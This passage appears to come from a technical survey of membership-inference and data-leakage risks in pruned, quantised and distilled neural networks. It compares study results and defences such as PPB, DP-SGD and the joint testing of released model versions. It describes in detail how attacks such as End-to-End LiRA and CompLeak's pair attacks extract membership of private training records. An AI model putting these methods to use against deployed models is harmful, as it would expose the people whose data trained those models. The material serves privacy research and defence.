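| Dataset | Network | Attack accuracy, unpruned → pruned | Test accuracy, unpruned → pruned |
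|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5 | 67.0% → 53.4% | 99.3% → 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 62.0% → 59.0% | 91.3% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 62.8% → 59.0% | 90.1% → 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 67.6% → 58.6% | 64.8% → 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 69.9% → 63.5% | 73.5% → 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 66.2% → 62.7% | 64.1% → 57.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.2% → 61.3% | 69.8% → 69.3% |
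| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 66.9% → 64.8% | 71.9% → 68.8% |

Attack accuracy fell in every row. MobileNetV2, which is already compact, lost 3 to 6 points of test accuracy, while attack accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The larger networks lost almost no test accuracy.

The results support the capacity argument less than they appear to. The pruned VGG16 still classified 99.2% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, against 99.7% before pruning, so it had enough capacity to fit nearly all of them. But its training loss settled at a higher level, meaning it was less confident in its predictions. Other forms of regularisation can have the same effect, and the unpruned networks in this comparison had 300 epochs of plain training. Jebreel and Sánchez cut leakage on CIFAR-10 by roughly three quarters with better regularisation and no pruning.

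One of the baselines also looks wrong. On MNIST, the attack was 78.5% accurate against a network trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 6.28, compared with 67.0% against the undefended network. Such a result is possible at an epsilon that large, but noisy training normally lowers leakage, so Wang and colleagues may have set up that comparison incorrectly.

They also tested adversarial regularisation, which trains an attack model alongside the target and penalises the target whenever the attack succeeds. Combining it with pruning reduced attack accuracy on the CIFAR-10 VGG16 to 54.7% and lowered test accuracy by about two points. On CIFAR-100, the combination reduced test accuracy from 66.9% to 54.7%, but attack accuracy fell by only one more point.

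### Lottery tickets and networks that start sparse

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. To find one of these "winning tickets", a developer trains the full network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values, and trains the smaller network for the same length of time.

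Lottery tickets are useful for testing whether sparsity or extra training causes the leakage in pruned networks, because a ticket's weights have had the same amount of training as the original network's. However, which weights are kept also depends on the data.

Bagmar, Maiya and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Lottery Ticket Networks*, expected lottery tickets to leak less because they overfit less, but found almost no difference. Attack accuracy was 74.4% for both the full network and the ticket on CIFAR-100, and 94.4% against 94.0% on ImageNet. Attack accuracy rose slightly with sparsity, then dropped at very high sparsity. The CIFAR-10 result, 50.3% against 50.4%, is uninformative because the attack failed on both networks.

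These results suggest that removing weights by itself has little effect on leakage, and that extra training causes much of the leakage in pruned and retrained networks. The evidence is thin, though, because Bagmar and colleagues used one simple attack and did not report their networks' test accuracy. Their 94% result on an ImageNet ResNet-18 is also far above the 66% that Wang and colleagues measured on the same architecture and dataset, so something other than pruning must differ between the two set-ups.

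Gonon and colleagues tested "butterfly" networks, which need no pruning. Each large weight matrix in a butterfly network is a product of several sparse ones. The positions of the non-zero weights are fixed before training, so the network trains only once and the pattern of zeros can't reveal anything about the data. With 8.5% to 32.3% of the usual number of weights, these networks had about the same trade-off between accuracy and leakage as networks pruned over many rounds.

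They express the trade-off with a defence score of $200 - 2A$, where $A$ is the attack accuracy in per cent, so the score runs from 0 for a perfect attack to 100 for one that does no better than guessing. When a network kept between 3.4% and 17.3% of its weights, a 1% relative loss in accuracy came with a defence score about 3.6% higher. For an attack that had been right 60% of the time, this would lower its accuracy to about 58.6%. The gain is small, and the butterfly networks also used different learning rates and weight decay from the dense one.

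### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Training during or after pruning | Attack on pruned and unpruned networks | Task accuracy after pruning | Attack accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Retraining of surviving weights | Same | Fell with severe pruning | Higher with moderate pruning |
| Yuan and Zhang | Retraining of surviving weights | Different in the main comparison | Similar at low sparsity | Higher in most cases |
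| Wang and colleagues | Continued training while weights shrink | Same | Lower for MobileNetV2, otherwise similar | Lower |
| Bagmar and colleagues | Full training from the original starting weights | Same | Not reported | About equal |
| Gonon and colleagues | 24 rounds of retraining | Same | Lower | Lower above about 83% sparsity |

All five pipelines reuse the private data, so reuse alone can't explain the conflicting results. A more plausible explanation is how much training the pruned network received compared with the unpruned one. Leakage rose in the two studies where researchers pruned a fully trained network and then trained it further, and it stayed level where both networks received equal training. The networks that Gonon and colleagues retrained 24 times are the exception, perhaps because the researchers restored earlier weights before each removal.

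Sparsity matters too. Yuan and Zhang's networks lost between 50% and 90% of their weights, while most of Wang and colleagues' networks lost at least 90%. The two studies therefore overlap more than Gonon and colleagues imply when they describe Yuan and Zhang's networks as keeping more than half their weights.

The unpruned baseline may matter as much as either factor. Yuan and Zhang trained their original networks with early stopping and weight decay, so pruning had less overfitting to remove, whereas Wang and colleagues compared pruning with plain training. A developer who already regularises a network well therefore has little reason to expect the drops in the first table.

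### Defending the retraining stage

Instead of relying on sparsity, a developer can change how retraining works. Yuan and Zhang designed a defence for this stage called pair-based posterior balancing (PPB). It adds a penalty when the network is much more confident about one training record than another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}(f_p(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{(j,k)} KL\big(R(f_p(x_j)) \,\|\, R(f_p(x_k))\big).$$

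The left-hand sum is the ordinary loss. In the penalty, $R$ sorts a record's predicted probabilities from largest to smallest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL(P\|Q) = \sum P\log(P/Q)$, measures how much two sorted lists differ, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Comparing every pair would take too long, so PPB splits each batch into random pairs, which gives 64 comparisons for a batch of 128.

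Sorting lets the network predict different classes for the two records. Suppose it gives one record probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the other 2%, 60% and 38%. The sorted lists are 90, 8, 2 and 60, 38, 2, and the penalty is about 0.24. If the sorted lists were the same, the penalty would be zero even if the predicted classes differed.

Both records in each pair come from the training set, so the penalty never compares members with non-members. A network that gave every training record 99.9% confidence would have a penalty near zero and could still leak badly. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller confidence gap, but both that gap and the sensitivity gap shrank in Yuan and Zhang's experiments.

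PPB was tested against two kinds of attacker. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know about the defence and trains shadow models without it. Against this attacker, PPB reduced attack accuracy to around 50% in most settings, with little loss of test accuracy.

An attack accuracy of 50% may only mean that the attacker used the wrong threshold. Suppose undefended shadow models average 98% confidence on members and 80% on non-members, so the attacker sets a threshold of 90%. If the defended target averages 70% on members and 60% on non-members, the attacker labels nearly every record a non-member and is right half the time. A threshold of 65% would still separate many members from non-members.

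An adaptive attacker finds the better threshold by training and pruning shadow models with the same defence. Yuan and Zhang ran SAMIA in this way, and PPB's protection was weaker, though attack accuracy was still lower than with no added defence. The other methods in the same tests did as follows:

- **Early stopping and weight decay** served as the baseline. Training stopped once the loss on held-out data had failed to improve for five passes. All the other defences included these measures, so their results show what each one added.
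- **Adversarial regularisation** was about as good as PPB after L1 unstructured pruning and network slimming, even against the adaptive attacker. It gave a poor balance of accuracy and privacy after L1 and L2 structured pruning, where PPB was best. Yuan and Zhang think this is because it mainly reduces the confidence gap, which unstructured pruning and slimming widen most.
- **DP-SGD** rarely lowered attack accuracy without a heavy loss of test accuracy, over noise settings from 0.01 to 100.

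The charts behind these comparisons leave out any setting that raised attack accuracy or kept less than 75% of the baseline's test accuracy. They therefore show each method at its better settings, and a developer who picked a setting without running attacks could get worse results. Of these defences, only DP-SGD comes with a privacy guarantee. It can also be combined with sparsity. Gonon and colleagues cite studies in which sparse networks trained with DP-SGD were more accurate than dense ones under the same guarantee.

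### Selective pruning of language models

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried pruning these models without retraining them afterward. The post-processing rule then applies to the whole pruning step, as long as the choice of what to remove depends only on the weights.

Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, removed the smallest weights from Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They prompted each model with the beginnings of 5,000 sequences from the training data and counted how often it completed the text word for word. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

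Before pruning, the largest model completed 2.2% of the sequences. Pruning across all its layers reduced this to 1.4% and raised perplexity from 7.4 to 8.2. Pruning only the attention layers, which relate the words in a passage to one another, reduced it to 0.8% but raised perplexity to 10.8. Some of the smaller figures are unreliable. For example, the same unpruned 410-million-weight model has a rate of 1.5% with 50-token prompts in one set of results and 0.5% in another.

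Gupta and colleagues recommend pruning as a defense against membership inference, but they did not run a membership attack. A model can stop reproducing a text verbatim and still predict it better than comparable new text, and that difference is enough for an attacker to infer membership.

*Prune the Leaky Neurons* tests membership inference against models pruned with JEPA-Prune, which targets neurons linked to private details. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on the real records and another on versions with the personal details replaced or masked. JEPA-Prune then compares how the two copies represent records whose names have leaked, estimates which neurons in the private copy account for the difference, and sets those neurons to zero without retraining the model afterwards.

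The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on synthetic texts containing personal details, after 0.8% to 3.2% of its neurons were removed. The reference attack compares the model's loss on a record with its loss on the same record before fine-tuning.

| Model | AUC, loss attack | AUC, reference attack | Members the reference attack found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.899 | 0.952 | 44.7% |
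| Random pruning | 0.786–0.867 | 0.873–0.932 | 17.5–31.6% |
| JEPA-Prune | 0.649–0.737 | 0.725–0.827 | 5.7–11.0% |

Random pruning removed the same number of neurons from the same layers, so the difference must come from which neurons JEPA-Prune chose. JEPA-Prune also made the model much worse at predicting its training text, with perplexity 1.6 to 2.6 times as high, while perplexity on new text stayed between 0.81 and 1.04 times the original. An older method, DEPN, lowered the AUC to between 0.540 and 0.595, but it ruined the model's predictions, raising perplexity on new text at least 258-fold.

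Even in the best result, the attacker correctly identifies members at nearly six times the rate at which it wrongly flags non-members, and neither attack was adapted to the pruning. The effect of pruning on performance also varied by model. On restaurant and business reviews, removing 0.8% of the neurons from Llama-3.2-1B raised its perplexity on new text 55-fold. The protection was also narrow, since pruning guided by leaked names barely changed the leakage of organisation names in tests on the same small model.

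JEPA-Prune also uses private records to choose which neurons to remove, so the post-processing rule doesn't cover it. Someone with the model's weights could see which neurons are missing, and that pattern depends on the records that leaked.

*CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) selectively prunes a network so that its internal representations reveal less about a private attribute of the input. Such attribute leakage is a different risk from membership inference.

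*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) keeps all the weights and adjusts a language model's internal activity only where it shows signs of recall. The method finds these places by measuring how much better the model predicts each token than a reference model with less exposure to the text does. The top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage, so a uniform change to the model would disturb many positions that contribute little. However, the correction runs while the model generates text, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

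### Recovering pruned memories

Pruning can also hide memorised data without removing it. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model that can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. Two earlier methods, NeMo and Wanda, prune the weights that seem responsible for this. Before pruning, the model could reproduce 98% of the memorised images in the test from their original captions. NeMo reduced this to 20% and Wanda to zero.

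The researchers then tested the pruned models with inputs other than the original captions. The share of images the models could reproduce rose to 99% after NeMo and 72% after Wanda. The same test on images the model had not memorised produced almost no copies, so the test was recovering stored images rather than forcing the model to draw any image the researchers chose.

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorized images aren't confined to a small set of weights. Different inputs that produced the same image activated the network in different ways, and the pruning methods selected different weights depending on the input. Removing more weights with Wanda eliminated the images but badly damaged the model's ability to generate others. Fine-tuning the whole model against many inputs that produced the memorized images worked better, leaving only 2% of them recoverable without reducing image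 quality.

These experiments concern image generators and measure copying, a stronger form of leakage than membership inference. They still weaken the case for selective pruning in language models, where most tests use a fixed set of prompts or attacks. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* acknowledges the related risk that removed content may resurface after further fine-tuning or quantisation.

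## Compressed copies released beside the original model

Developers often publish a compressed model and keep the original available. *CompLeak* cites the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which offers the image network MobileNetV2 at both 32-bit and 8-bit precision, and TCL Research Europe, which offers another network unpruned and at three levels of pruning. An attacker can query every version on the same record and compare the outputs. The differences can reveal membership even when each version leaks little by itself.

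### What a second version adds

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, explain the problem with a simple average. Suppose someone publishes the average $\mu_0$ of 990 people's records, then adds ten people and publishes the new average $\mu_1$. Anyone can now work out the average of the ten newcomers:

$$\frac{1000\,\mu_1 - 990\,\mu_0}{10}.$$

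Membership inference on an average works well only if each record contains many more measurements than there are records in the average. With 100 measurements per person, an attacker can't reliably tell who is in an average of 1,000 people, but can tell who is in an average of ten.

To identify records added when a model is updated, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues run a standard attack on the old and new models separately and combine the two scores, because one neural network can't be neatly subtracted from another. On small images of clothing, access to both models raised attack accuracy on the added records from 52% to 79%. Combining only the yes-or-no verdicts gave no advantage, so the attacker needs the detailed scores. The risk was higher when the new records came from a markedly different distribution from the original data.

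Deleting records creates a similar pair of models. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) cites work showing that deletion can put a person's data at greater risk if the attacker has the models from before and after. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a pair also leaks information about the records the developer kept.

Nasr and colleagues tested an attack with white-box access to two snapshots of a model. They trained each network on 60% of its training data, then fine-tuned it on the other 40%. Using both snapshots, the attack distinguished the first training set from the added one with 58.4% to 64.4% accuracy, depending on the dataset and network. If a developer starts from public data and fine-tunes on private records, the attacker learns which records were private. The accuracy is modest, however, because always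 answering "first set" would score 60% if the test kept the 60:40 split. The second snapshot also did little to separate members of the first set from non-members, with accuracy of 68.4% to 75.4%, almost the same as in their attacks on single models.

A compressed copy normally has the same training records as the original, so comparing the two shows how compression and any retraining changed the model's predictions, rather than isolating a new batch of records. The change may differ between members and non-members. *CompLeak* reports that removing 40% of a MobileNetV2's weights shifted its predicted probabilities more on members than on non-members.

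A compressed copy computed only from the original model's weights gives no new information to an attacker who already has those weights, by the post-processing rule. It may still help an attacker who can only query the original. If the copy is retrained on the private records, it can give both attackers new information.

### Attacks on one, two and several versions

*CompLeak* considers an attacker who sees one version, the original and one copy, or several copies with or without the original. The attacker has black-box access to the full list of class probabilities, has separate data from the same distribution, and knows the architecture and the compression settings. The copies came from three methods:

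- **Pruning** removed the smallest 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the weights, followed by retraining.
- **Quantisation** stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The developer continued training while simulating the lower precision, so the network could adapt to it.
- **Weight clustering** sorted each layer's weights into 4, 8 or 16 groups and gave every weight in a group the same value.

To attack an original model and its compressed copy as a pair, the attacker trains a shadow model, compresses it in the same way as the target, and queries both versions on known members and non-members. For each record, the attacker sorts the original's probabilities from largest to smallest, puts the copy's probabilities in the same class order, and joins the two lists. A classifier learns which combinations indicate membership. If there are several copies, another classifier combines the predictions from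 all the pairs with the record's loss under each copy.

The table gives results for a VGG16 trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. The single-version rows use RMIA, an attack related to LiRA that needs less compute and compares the model's output on the record with its outputs on other random records.

| Versions queried | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Attack accuracy | AUC |
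|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 66.9% | 0.737 |
| 70%-pruned copy | 3.1% | 66.8% | 0.733 |
| 8-bit copy | 3.2% | 66.4% | 0.729 |
| Original and 70%-pruned copy | 42.1% | 84.2% | 0.928 |
| Original and 8-bit copy | 81.0% | 91.1% | 0.983 |
| Original and 16-cluster copy | 67.2% | 93.2% | 0.987 |
| Original and all eight copies | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.999 |
| All eight copies, no original | 8.8% | 71.4% | 0.806 |

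An attacker with both the original and the 8-bit copy finds about 24 times as many members as an attacker with only the original. A developer who tested each version separately would miss this and conclude that compression was harmless in this case.

Most of the attack's gain comes from access to the original model. *CompLeak* reports that using all eight copies without the original raises AUC by 14.2 points over SAMIA. The gain over RMIA on the best single copy is only 6.8 points. The four pruned copies together revealed only 2.6% of members, fewer than RMIA found from the 60%-pruned copy alone. The original probably matters because it is the only version from before the retraining, so without it the attacker can't see what the retraining changed.

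The researchers also tested whether a second uncompressed model would expose members, by training four more networks with different random seeds and settings and pairing each with the original. Attacks on these pairs identified 12.4% to 16.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and using all four together identified 20.6%. Access to two models trained on the same data is therefore a substantial risk even without compression, and the compressed copies increased it.

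This control doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of extra training. Doing so would again require an uncompressed copy that was trained for longer than the original. The 8-bit result suggests that extra training matters a lot, because rounding to 8 bits changes a network very little, yet the original and its 8-bit copy leaked more than any pair with a pruned copy.

The effect was also much weaker on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet18, pairing the original with a pruned copy raised the best attack accuracy only from 71.8% to 72.6%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, attacks on the pairs identified at most 0.6% of members, while an older attack on the original alone identified 1.2%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the attack using the original and its 8-bit copy reached 97.0% accuracy.

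*CompLeak* attributes the contrast to the greater complexity of the Mini-ImageNet photographs. Another possibility is that retraining changed the CIFAR networks' predictions on members less because these networks had less left to learn. They already classified at least 99.9% of their training images correctly, compared with 91.7% on Mini-ImageNet and 78.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Retraining a pruned network on only part of its training data exposes that part more than the rest. When the researchers retrained an 80%-pruned CIFAR-10 network on a tenth of its training records, the pair attack was 64.2% accurate on those records and 61.0% on the rest. With nine tenths of the records, the figures were 61.8% and 61.4%. A developer who retrains on a small, carefully chosen set to save time therefore puts the records in that set at greater risk than the others.

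### Quantisation without retraining

Quantisation is a useful comparison with pruning because it often needs no retraining. To store a weight in $b$ bits, the developer divides the range of the weights into equal steps of size

$$\Delta = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

and rounds each weight to the nearest step. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.298 at 8 bits, 0.267 at 4 bits and 0 at 2 bits. Doing this to a finished model is called post-training quantisation. Many methods also use a small calibration set to choose the steps or the rounding, and if that set contains private records, the post-processing rule no longer covers the whole procedure.

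*CompLeak* tested a simple form of post-training quantisation on two language models, BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Giving the attacker the 8-bit copy as well as the original didn't help. The best attack on the pair was 78.8% accurate for BERT and 76.7% for GPT-2, compared with 83.7% and 79.6% for the best attack on the original alone. The pair contains at least as much information as the original, so the pair attack must have used that information poorly. Pairs with a pruned copy gained only one or two points on the same models, so it is hard to attribute the difference from the image results to the lack of retraining after quantisation.

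In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied post-training quantisation of single models in more detail. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, then quantised them to 4, 2 and 1.58 bits. At 1.58 bits, each weight can take three values ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$). They compared AdaRound, which learns whether to round each weight up or down; BRECQ, which adjusts blocks of layers together; and OBC, which quantises weights one at a time, starting with those that add least error. All three methods used 1,024 training records for calibration. They attacked the models using LiRA with 64 shadow models.

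At 4 bits, the networks' accuracy and leakage were almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% before AdaRound and 7.9% after. Precision below 4 bits reduced leakage considerably. On CIFAR-100, the share of members identified fell from 37.7% at full precision to 22.0% with AdaRound at 2 bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits, where test accuracy was 62.4% instead of 70.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, AdaRound at 1.58 bits reduced accuracy from 58% to 33%.

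Keeping the last layer at 8 bits recovered much of this loss, reducing the drop on Tiny-ImageNet from about 26 points to 5.6. Leakage rose but stayed below that of the ordinary 2-bit networks. The protection could also vary between runs. Over 100 runs on CIFAR-100, the 1.58-bit BRECQ networks fell into two groups, one of which leaked far more than the other.

These reductions may partly reflect a mismatch between the attack and the target. Zhang and colleagues describe quantising the target model but don't mention quantising the shadow models. If the shadow models stayed at full precision, LiRA compared a 1.58-bit network's scores with distributions fitted to the scores of full-precision networks. An attacker who also quantised the shadow models might find more members.

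Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, tested six quantisation methods against eight attacks, two of them white-box. Three of the methods work after training, and the other three adapt the network to low precision during training. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they quantised the activations (the numbers passed between layers) as well as the weights. The table shows RMIA's results at full precision and the range across the six methods at 4 bits.

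| Network and data | Attack accuracy, full → 4-bit | Members found at a 1% false positive rate, full → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 87.1% → 70.2–87.0% | 51.8% → 18.4–50.7% |
| MobileNetV2, CINIC-10 (images in ten classes) | 77.8% → 53.4–65.8% | 7.8% → 4.4–6.6% |
| Fully connected, Texas hospital records | 71.9% → 70.6–71.9% | 10.8% → 8.5–10.4% |
| Fully connected, location check-ins | 74.3% → 66.8–74.4% | 17.5% → 7.8–13.4% |

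Fu and colleagues conclude that quantising a model to 4 to 8 bits largely preserves the membership inference risk. In a closer test on the CIFAR-100 network, 8-bit quantisation had almost no effect. At 4 bits, the low end of the CIFAR-100 ranges comes from one method, BSQ, and the other five methods left attack accuracy above 81%.

They treat MobileNetV2 as the exception, because 4-bit quantisation brought most attacks on it close to random guessing. However, the right-hand column shows that RMIA still found 56% to 84% as many members as before quantisation. On the location data, by contrast, attack accuracy barely changed under most methods, while the share of members found fell by 24% to 55%. So 4-bit quantisation reduces leakage somewhat, but a developer could not predict by how much from average accuracy.

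At 2 bits, most attacks on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 did little better than guessing, but two of the quantisation methods also cut the network's accuracy on its own training images to about 1%, which is what random guessing gives with 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues' networks stayed usable at even lower precision, probably because the networks kept their activations at full precision. How much accuracy developers give up for privacy at low precision therefore depends heavily on what they quantise.

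Quantisation can also defeat an attack without removing the information the attack targets. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, studied attacks that reconstruct images from a model. One attack failed on 8-bit palmprint classifiers because the quantised networks provided no usable gradient. Attacks that need only the model's outputs do not face this obstacle.

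### What a publisher should measure

A publisher that releases several versions of a model should test them together, using an attack that draws on all of them. The test needs shadow models that go through the same training, compression and retraining as the real ones, so that the attack can learn from the differences between versions. The publisher should compare the result with the strongest attack on any single version, at a low false positive rate, and repeat the test each time it releases another copy. On Mini-ImageNet, *CompLeak*'s combined attack identified 40.2% of members using the original and one 60%-pruned copy, and 61.3% using three more pruned copies as well. If the developer retrained on a subset of the data, the publisher should report a separate result for the records in that subset.

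*An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2025) proposes an indicator for ranking quantisation methods by their security against the strongest possible attack. A publisher could also use it to choose a method before release. Fu and colleagues note that the paper's theory and experiments cover only simplified forms of quantisation. The indicator also assesses only the quantised model, so it doesn't replace a test of the original and quantised models together.

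Differential privacy guarantees must also be accounted for jointly. Under the basic rule for combining them, the epsilons add up, so two versions trained separately on the same records with an epsilon of 4 each have a combined epsilon of 8, which is too high to usefully limit attacks. A copy made only from the weights of a differentially private original does not increase the total epsilon.

*CompLeak* tested DP-SGD at epsilons of about 707 and 33, which are far too large for a useful privacy guarantee. But the noise reduced the share of members found by the best attack using both the original and compressed models from 40.4% to 13.8% and 10.2%, respectively. Attacks on either model alone found less than 1% in the same tests, so a publisher who checked the defended models one at a time would have missed most of the leakage.

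The set should include withdrawn versions. Even if a publisher withdraws the original when it releases the compressed copy, anyone who downloaded the original earlier can still compare the two.

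## How a teacher's training data shows through its student

A developer who distils a model can publish the student and keep the teacher private. Outsiders then never query a model trained on the teacher set, so researchers have often proposed distillation to protect those records. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski and colleagues tested how well this works, using attacks built on LiRA.

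Write the teacher as $f_T$, the student set as $D_S$ and the temperature as $H$. In the standard form of distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's answers:

$$D_Q = \{(x_i,\ \text{softmax}(f_T(x_i)/H)) : x_i \in D_S\}.$$

Softmax is the function that converts raw outputs into probabilities. Anything the student reveals about the teacher set must have passed through $D_Q$.

### Private teacher sets, private student sets and self-distillation

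The risk depends on which of the two datasets is sensitive.

| Case | Private records | Does the post-processing rule cover them? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private teacher set | The teacher's training data | Yes, if the student set is separate | Protecting the teacher's records |
| Private student set | The data the teacher labels | No | Adapting a general model to a sensitive task |
| Self-distillation | One dataset that serves as both | No | Improving accuracy or compressing a model |

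When the teacher's training set is private, Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the student's training set, which is often public. When the student's set is private, they assume that the attacker has the teacher's set.

The attacks also apply to model extraction, in which someone copies a commercial model by querying it many times and training their own model on the answers. The copy is a student of the original, so the person who made it can attack it freely and learn about the original's training data without ever querying the original on the records in question. A company that suspects someone of copying its model could use attacks on the student set to test whether the suspect model trained on queries the company had answered.

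### How one record affects the answers to others

One CIFAR-10 photograph in the teacher set shows a red parrot and is labeled "bird". Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on this photograph, using only predictions on ten other images from the student set. Only two of the ten show birds, and the other eight belong to different classes but have similar red hues.

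Training on a picture of a red parrot makes the teacher slightly more likely to classify red things as birds. For example, it might give a picture of a red car a 2% probability of being a bird, instead of the 1% it would have given without the parrot. A student that trains on the car learns to reproduce the 2%, and after many such images it picks up some of the teacher's link between red and birds. If an attacker then queries the student on the parrot, its confidence in "bird" will tend to be higher than if the teacher had never trained on the parrot.

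The most informative images are often more closely related to the record than in this example. For a yellow car, which the attack identified with 78% accuracy, all ten images were also of cars. For a yellow truck, which it identified with 74% accuracy, nine were of trucks and one was of an aeroplane.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated this kind of transfer by using data with no pattern to learn. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 language model as the teacher on 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels, so it could only memorise the pairs. A student trained on the teacher's answers for 20% of the sequences gave the right label for 21.3% of the rest. With 50% of the sequences it got 52.4% right, and with 80% it got 65.2%. Guessing would have been right 0.1% of the time. The students could only have learned these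 labels from the teacher's answers about other, unrelated sequences.

The conditions favoured transfer, because the students had the same architecture as the teacher and trained on part of its training set. In Jagielski and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher and student training sets shared no records.

### Transfer LiRA and End-to-End LiRA

A student never trains on the teacher's records, so the attacker has to decide which models to use for LiRA's two curves. Jagielski and colleagues tried two options.

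In Transfer LiRA, the attacker trains shadow teachers, half of them on the record, but doesn't distill them into students. The attacker fits one curve to the scores of the teachers trained on the record and another to the scores of the rest. The attacker then queries the target student on the record and compares its score with both curves, as if the student were a teacher. This works only to the extent that students and teachers make similar predictions. Its advantage is that the attacker needs data resembling the teacher set but doesn't need the student set.

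End-to-End LiRA repeats the whole pipeline:

1. Train shadow teachers on random subsets of suitable data, so that about half of them train on the record.
2. Run each shadow teacher on the student set and record its answers.
3. Train a shadow student on each set of answers.
4. Query the shadow students on the record. Fit one curve to the scores of students whose teachers trained on it, and another to the scores of the rest.
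5. Query the target student on the record and compute the likelihood ratio from the two curves.

The curves now describe students, so they reflect any effect distillation has on the scores. If distillation shrinks the difference between members and non-members, the curves move closer together and the attacker can set the threshold accordingly. However, the attacker must know the student set and train two models for every one that ordinary LiRA requires.

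Jagielski and colleagues ran the attacks on four datasets. They removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 and split the remaining images into a teacher set of 30,000 and a student set of 14,725. The teacher and student sets each had 20,000 records for both the Texas hospital data and the shoppers' purchases. The fourth dataset was Wikipedia text, on which they trained a small four-layer language model. Most attacks used 100 shadow models.

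They measured the risk to each record separately by counting how often, across more than 1,000 target models, the attack correctly inferred whether that record was in the teacher set. They did this for attacks on the teachers and for attacks on the students, to see how much distillation protected each record.

Distillation lowered both the average attack accuracy and the share of members found at low false positive rates, compared with attacks on the teachers. But for 5% of the records (1,500 photographs in the CIFAR-10 teacher set), it lowered attack accuracy by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on the purchase data and 4 points on the hospital data.

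Attack accuracy on a record may drop only slightly from teacher to student because it was already low on the teacher. If an attack on the teacher is right 54% of the time, its accuracy can fall by only 4 points before it is no better than guessing. However, according to Jagielski and colleagues, the records with small drops had a wide range of accuracies on the teacher, so some were badly exposed and stayed that way. Random error explains some of the variation between records, since each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but distillation clearly protected some records much more than others that had been equally exposed.

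The records most exposed through the teacher also tended to be the most exposed through the student, so anything that reduces the teacher's leakage should reduce the student's too. If the developer trains the teacher with DP-SGD and the student's training set is separate from the teacher's, the post-processing rule extends the teacher's privacy guarantee to the student.

End-to-End LiRA clearly outperformed a simple threshold on the model's output. Earlier studies of distillation used attacks similar to that threshold, so they could have missed much of the leakage.

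### Finding members from the teacher's answers alone

To find out how the answers carry information about the teacher set, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only $D_Q$. The attacker can't query any model on the target record and must infer its membership from the teacher's answers about other records.

The attack starts by training shadow teachers with and without the record. For teacher record $j$ and each student record $i$, the attacker fits one normal curve to the outputs of shadow teachers that trained on $j$ and another to the outputs of those that did not. The real teacher's output on student record $i$ is $s_i$. Dividing the height of the first curve at $s_i$ by the height of the second gives a likelihood ratio, and the attacker multiplies the ratios from many student records:

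$$\Lambda_j = \prod_{i \in Q_j} \frac{p^{\text{in}}_{j,i}(s_i)}{p^{\text{out}}_{j,i}(s_i)}.$$

$Q_j$ is the set of student records that the attacker uses for record $j$. Weak evidence accumulates through multiplication, so ten student records that each favour membership by a factor of 1.2 together favour it by a factor of about 6.

In its plainest form, with all student records included, the attack did no better than guessing. Two changes made it work:

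- The attacker uses the raw output for the teacher record's class. To test for the parrot, the attacker looks at how strongly the teacher rated the red car as a bird, because training on the parrot affects that number more than it affects the rating for "car".
- The attacker keeps only the student records with the largest gap between the means of the two curves. Most of the 14,725 student images carry no information about a given teacher record, but the fitted curves for each of them contain some error, and multiplying thousands of ratios lets those errors swamp the signal. In the tests that compared versions of the attack, $Q_j$ contained just ten images.

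The formula treats the student records as independent evidence, but they aren't fully independent. A teacher that happens to give one red car too high a probability of being a bird will probably do the same for the next one. The product can therefore overstate the strength of the evidence, which is one reason this attack is not the best possible one.

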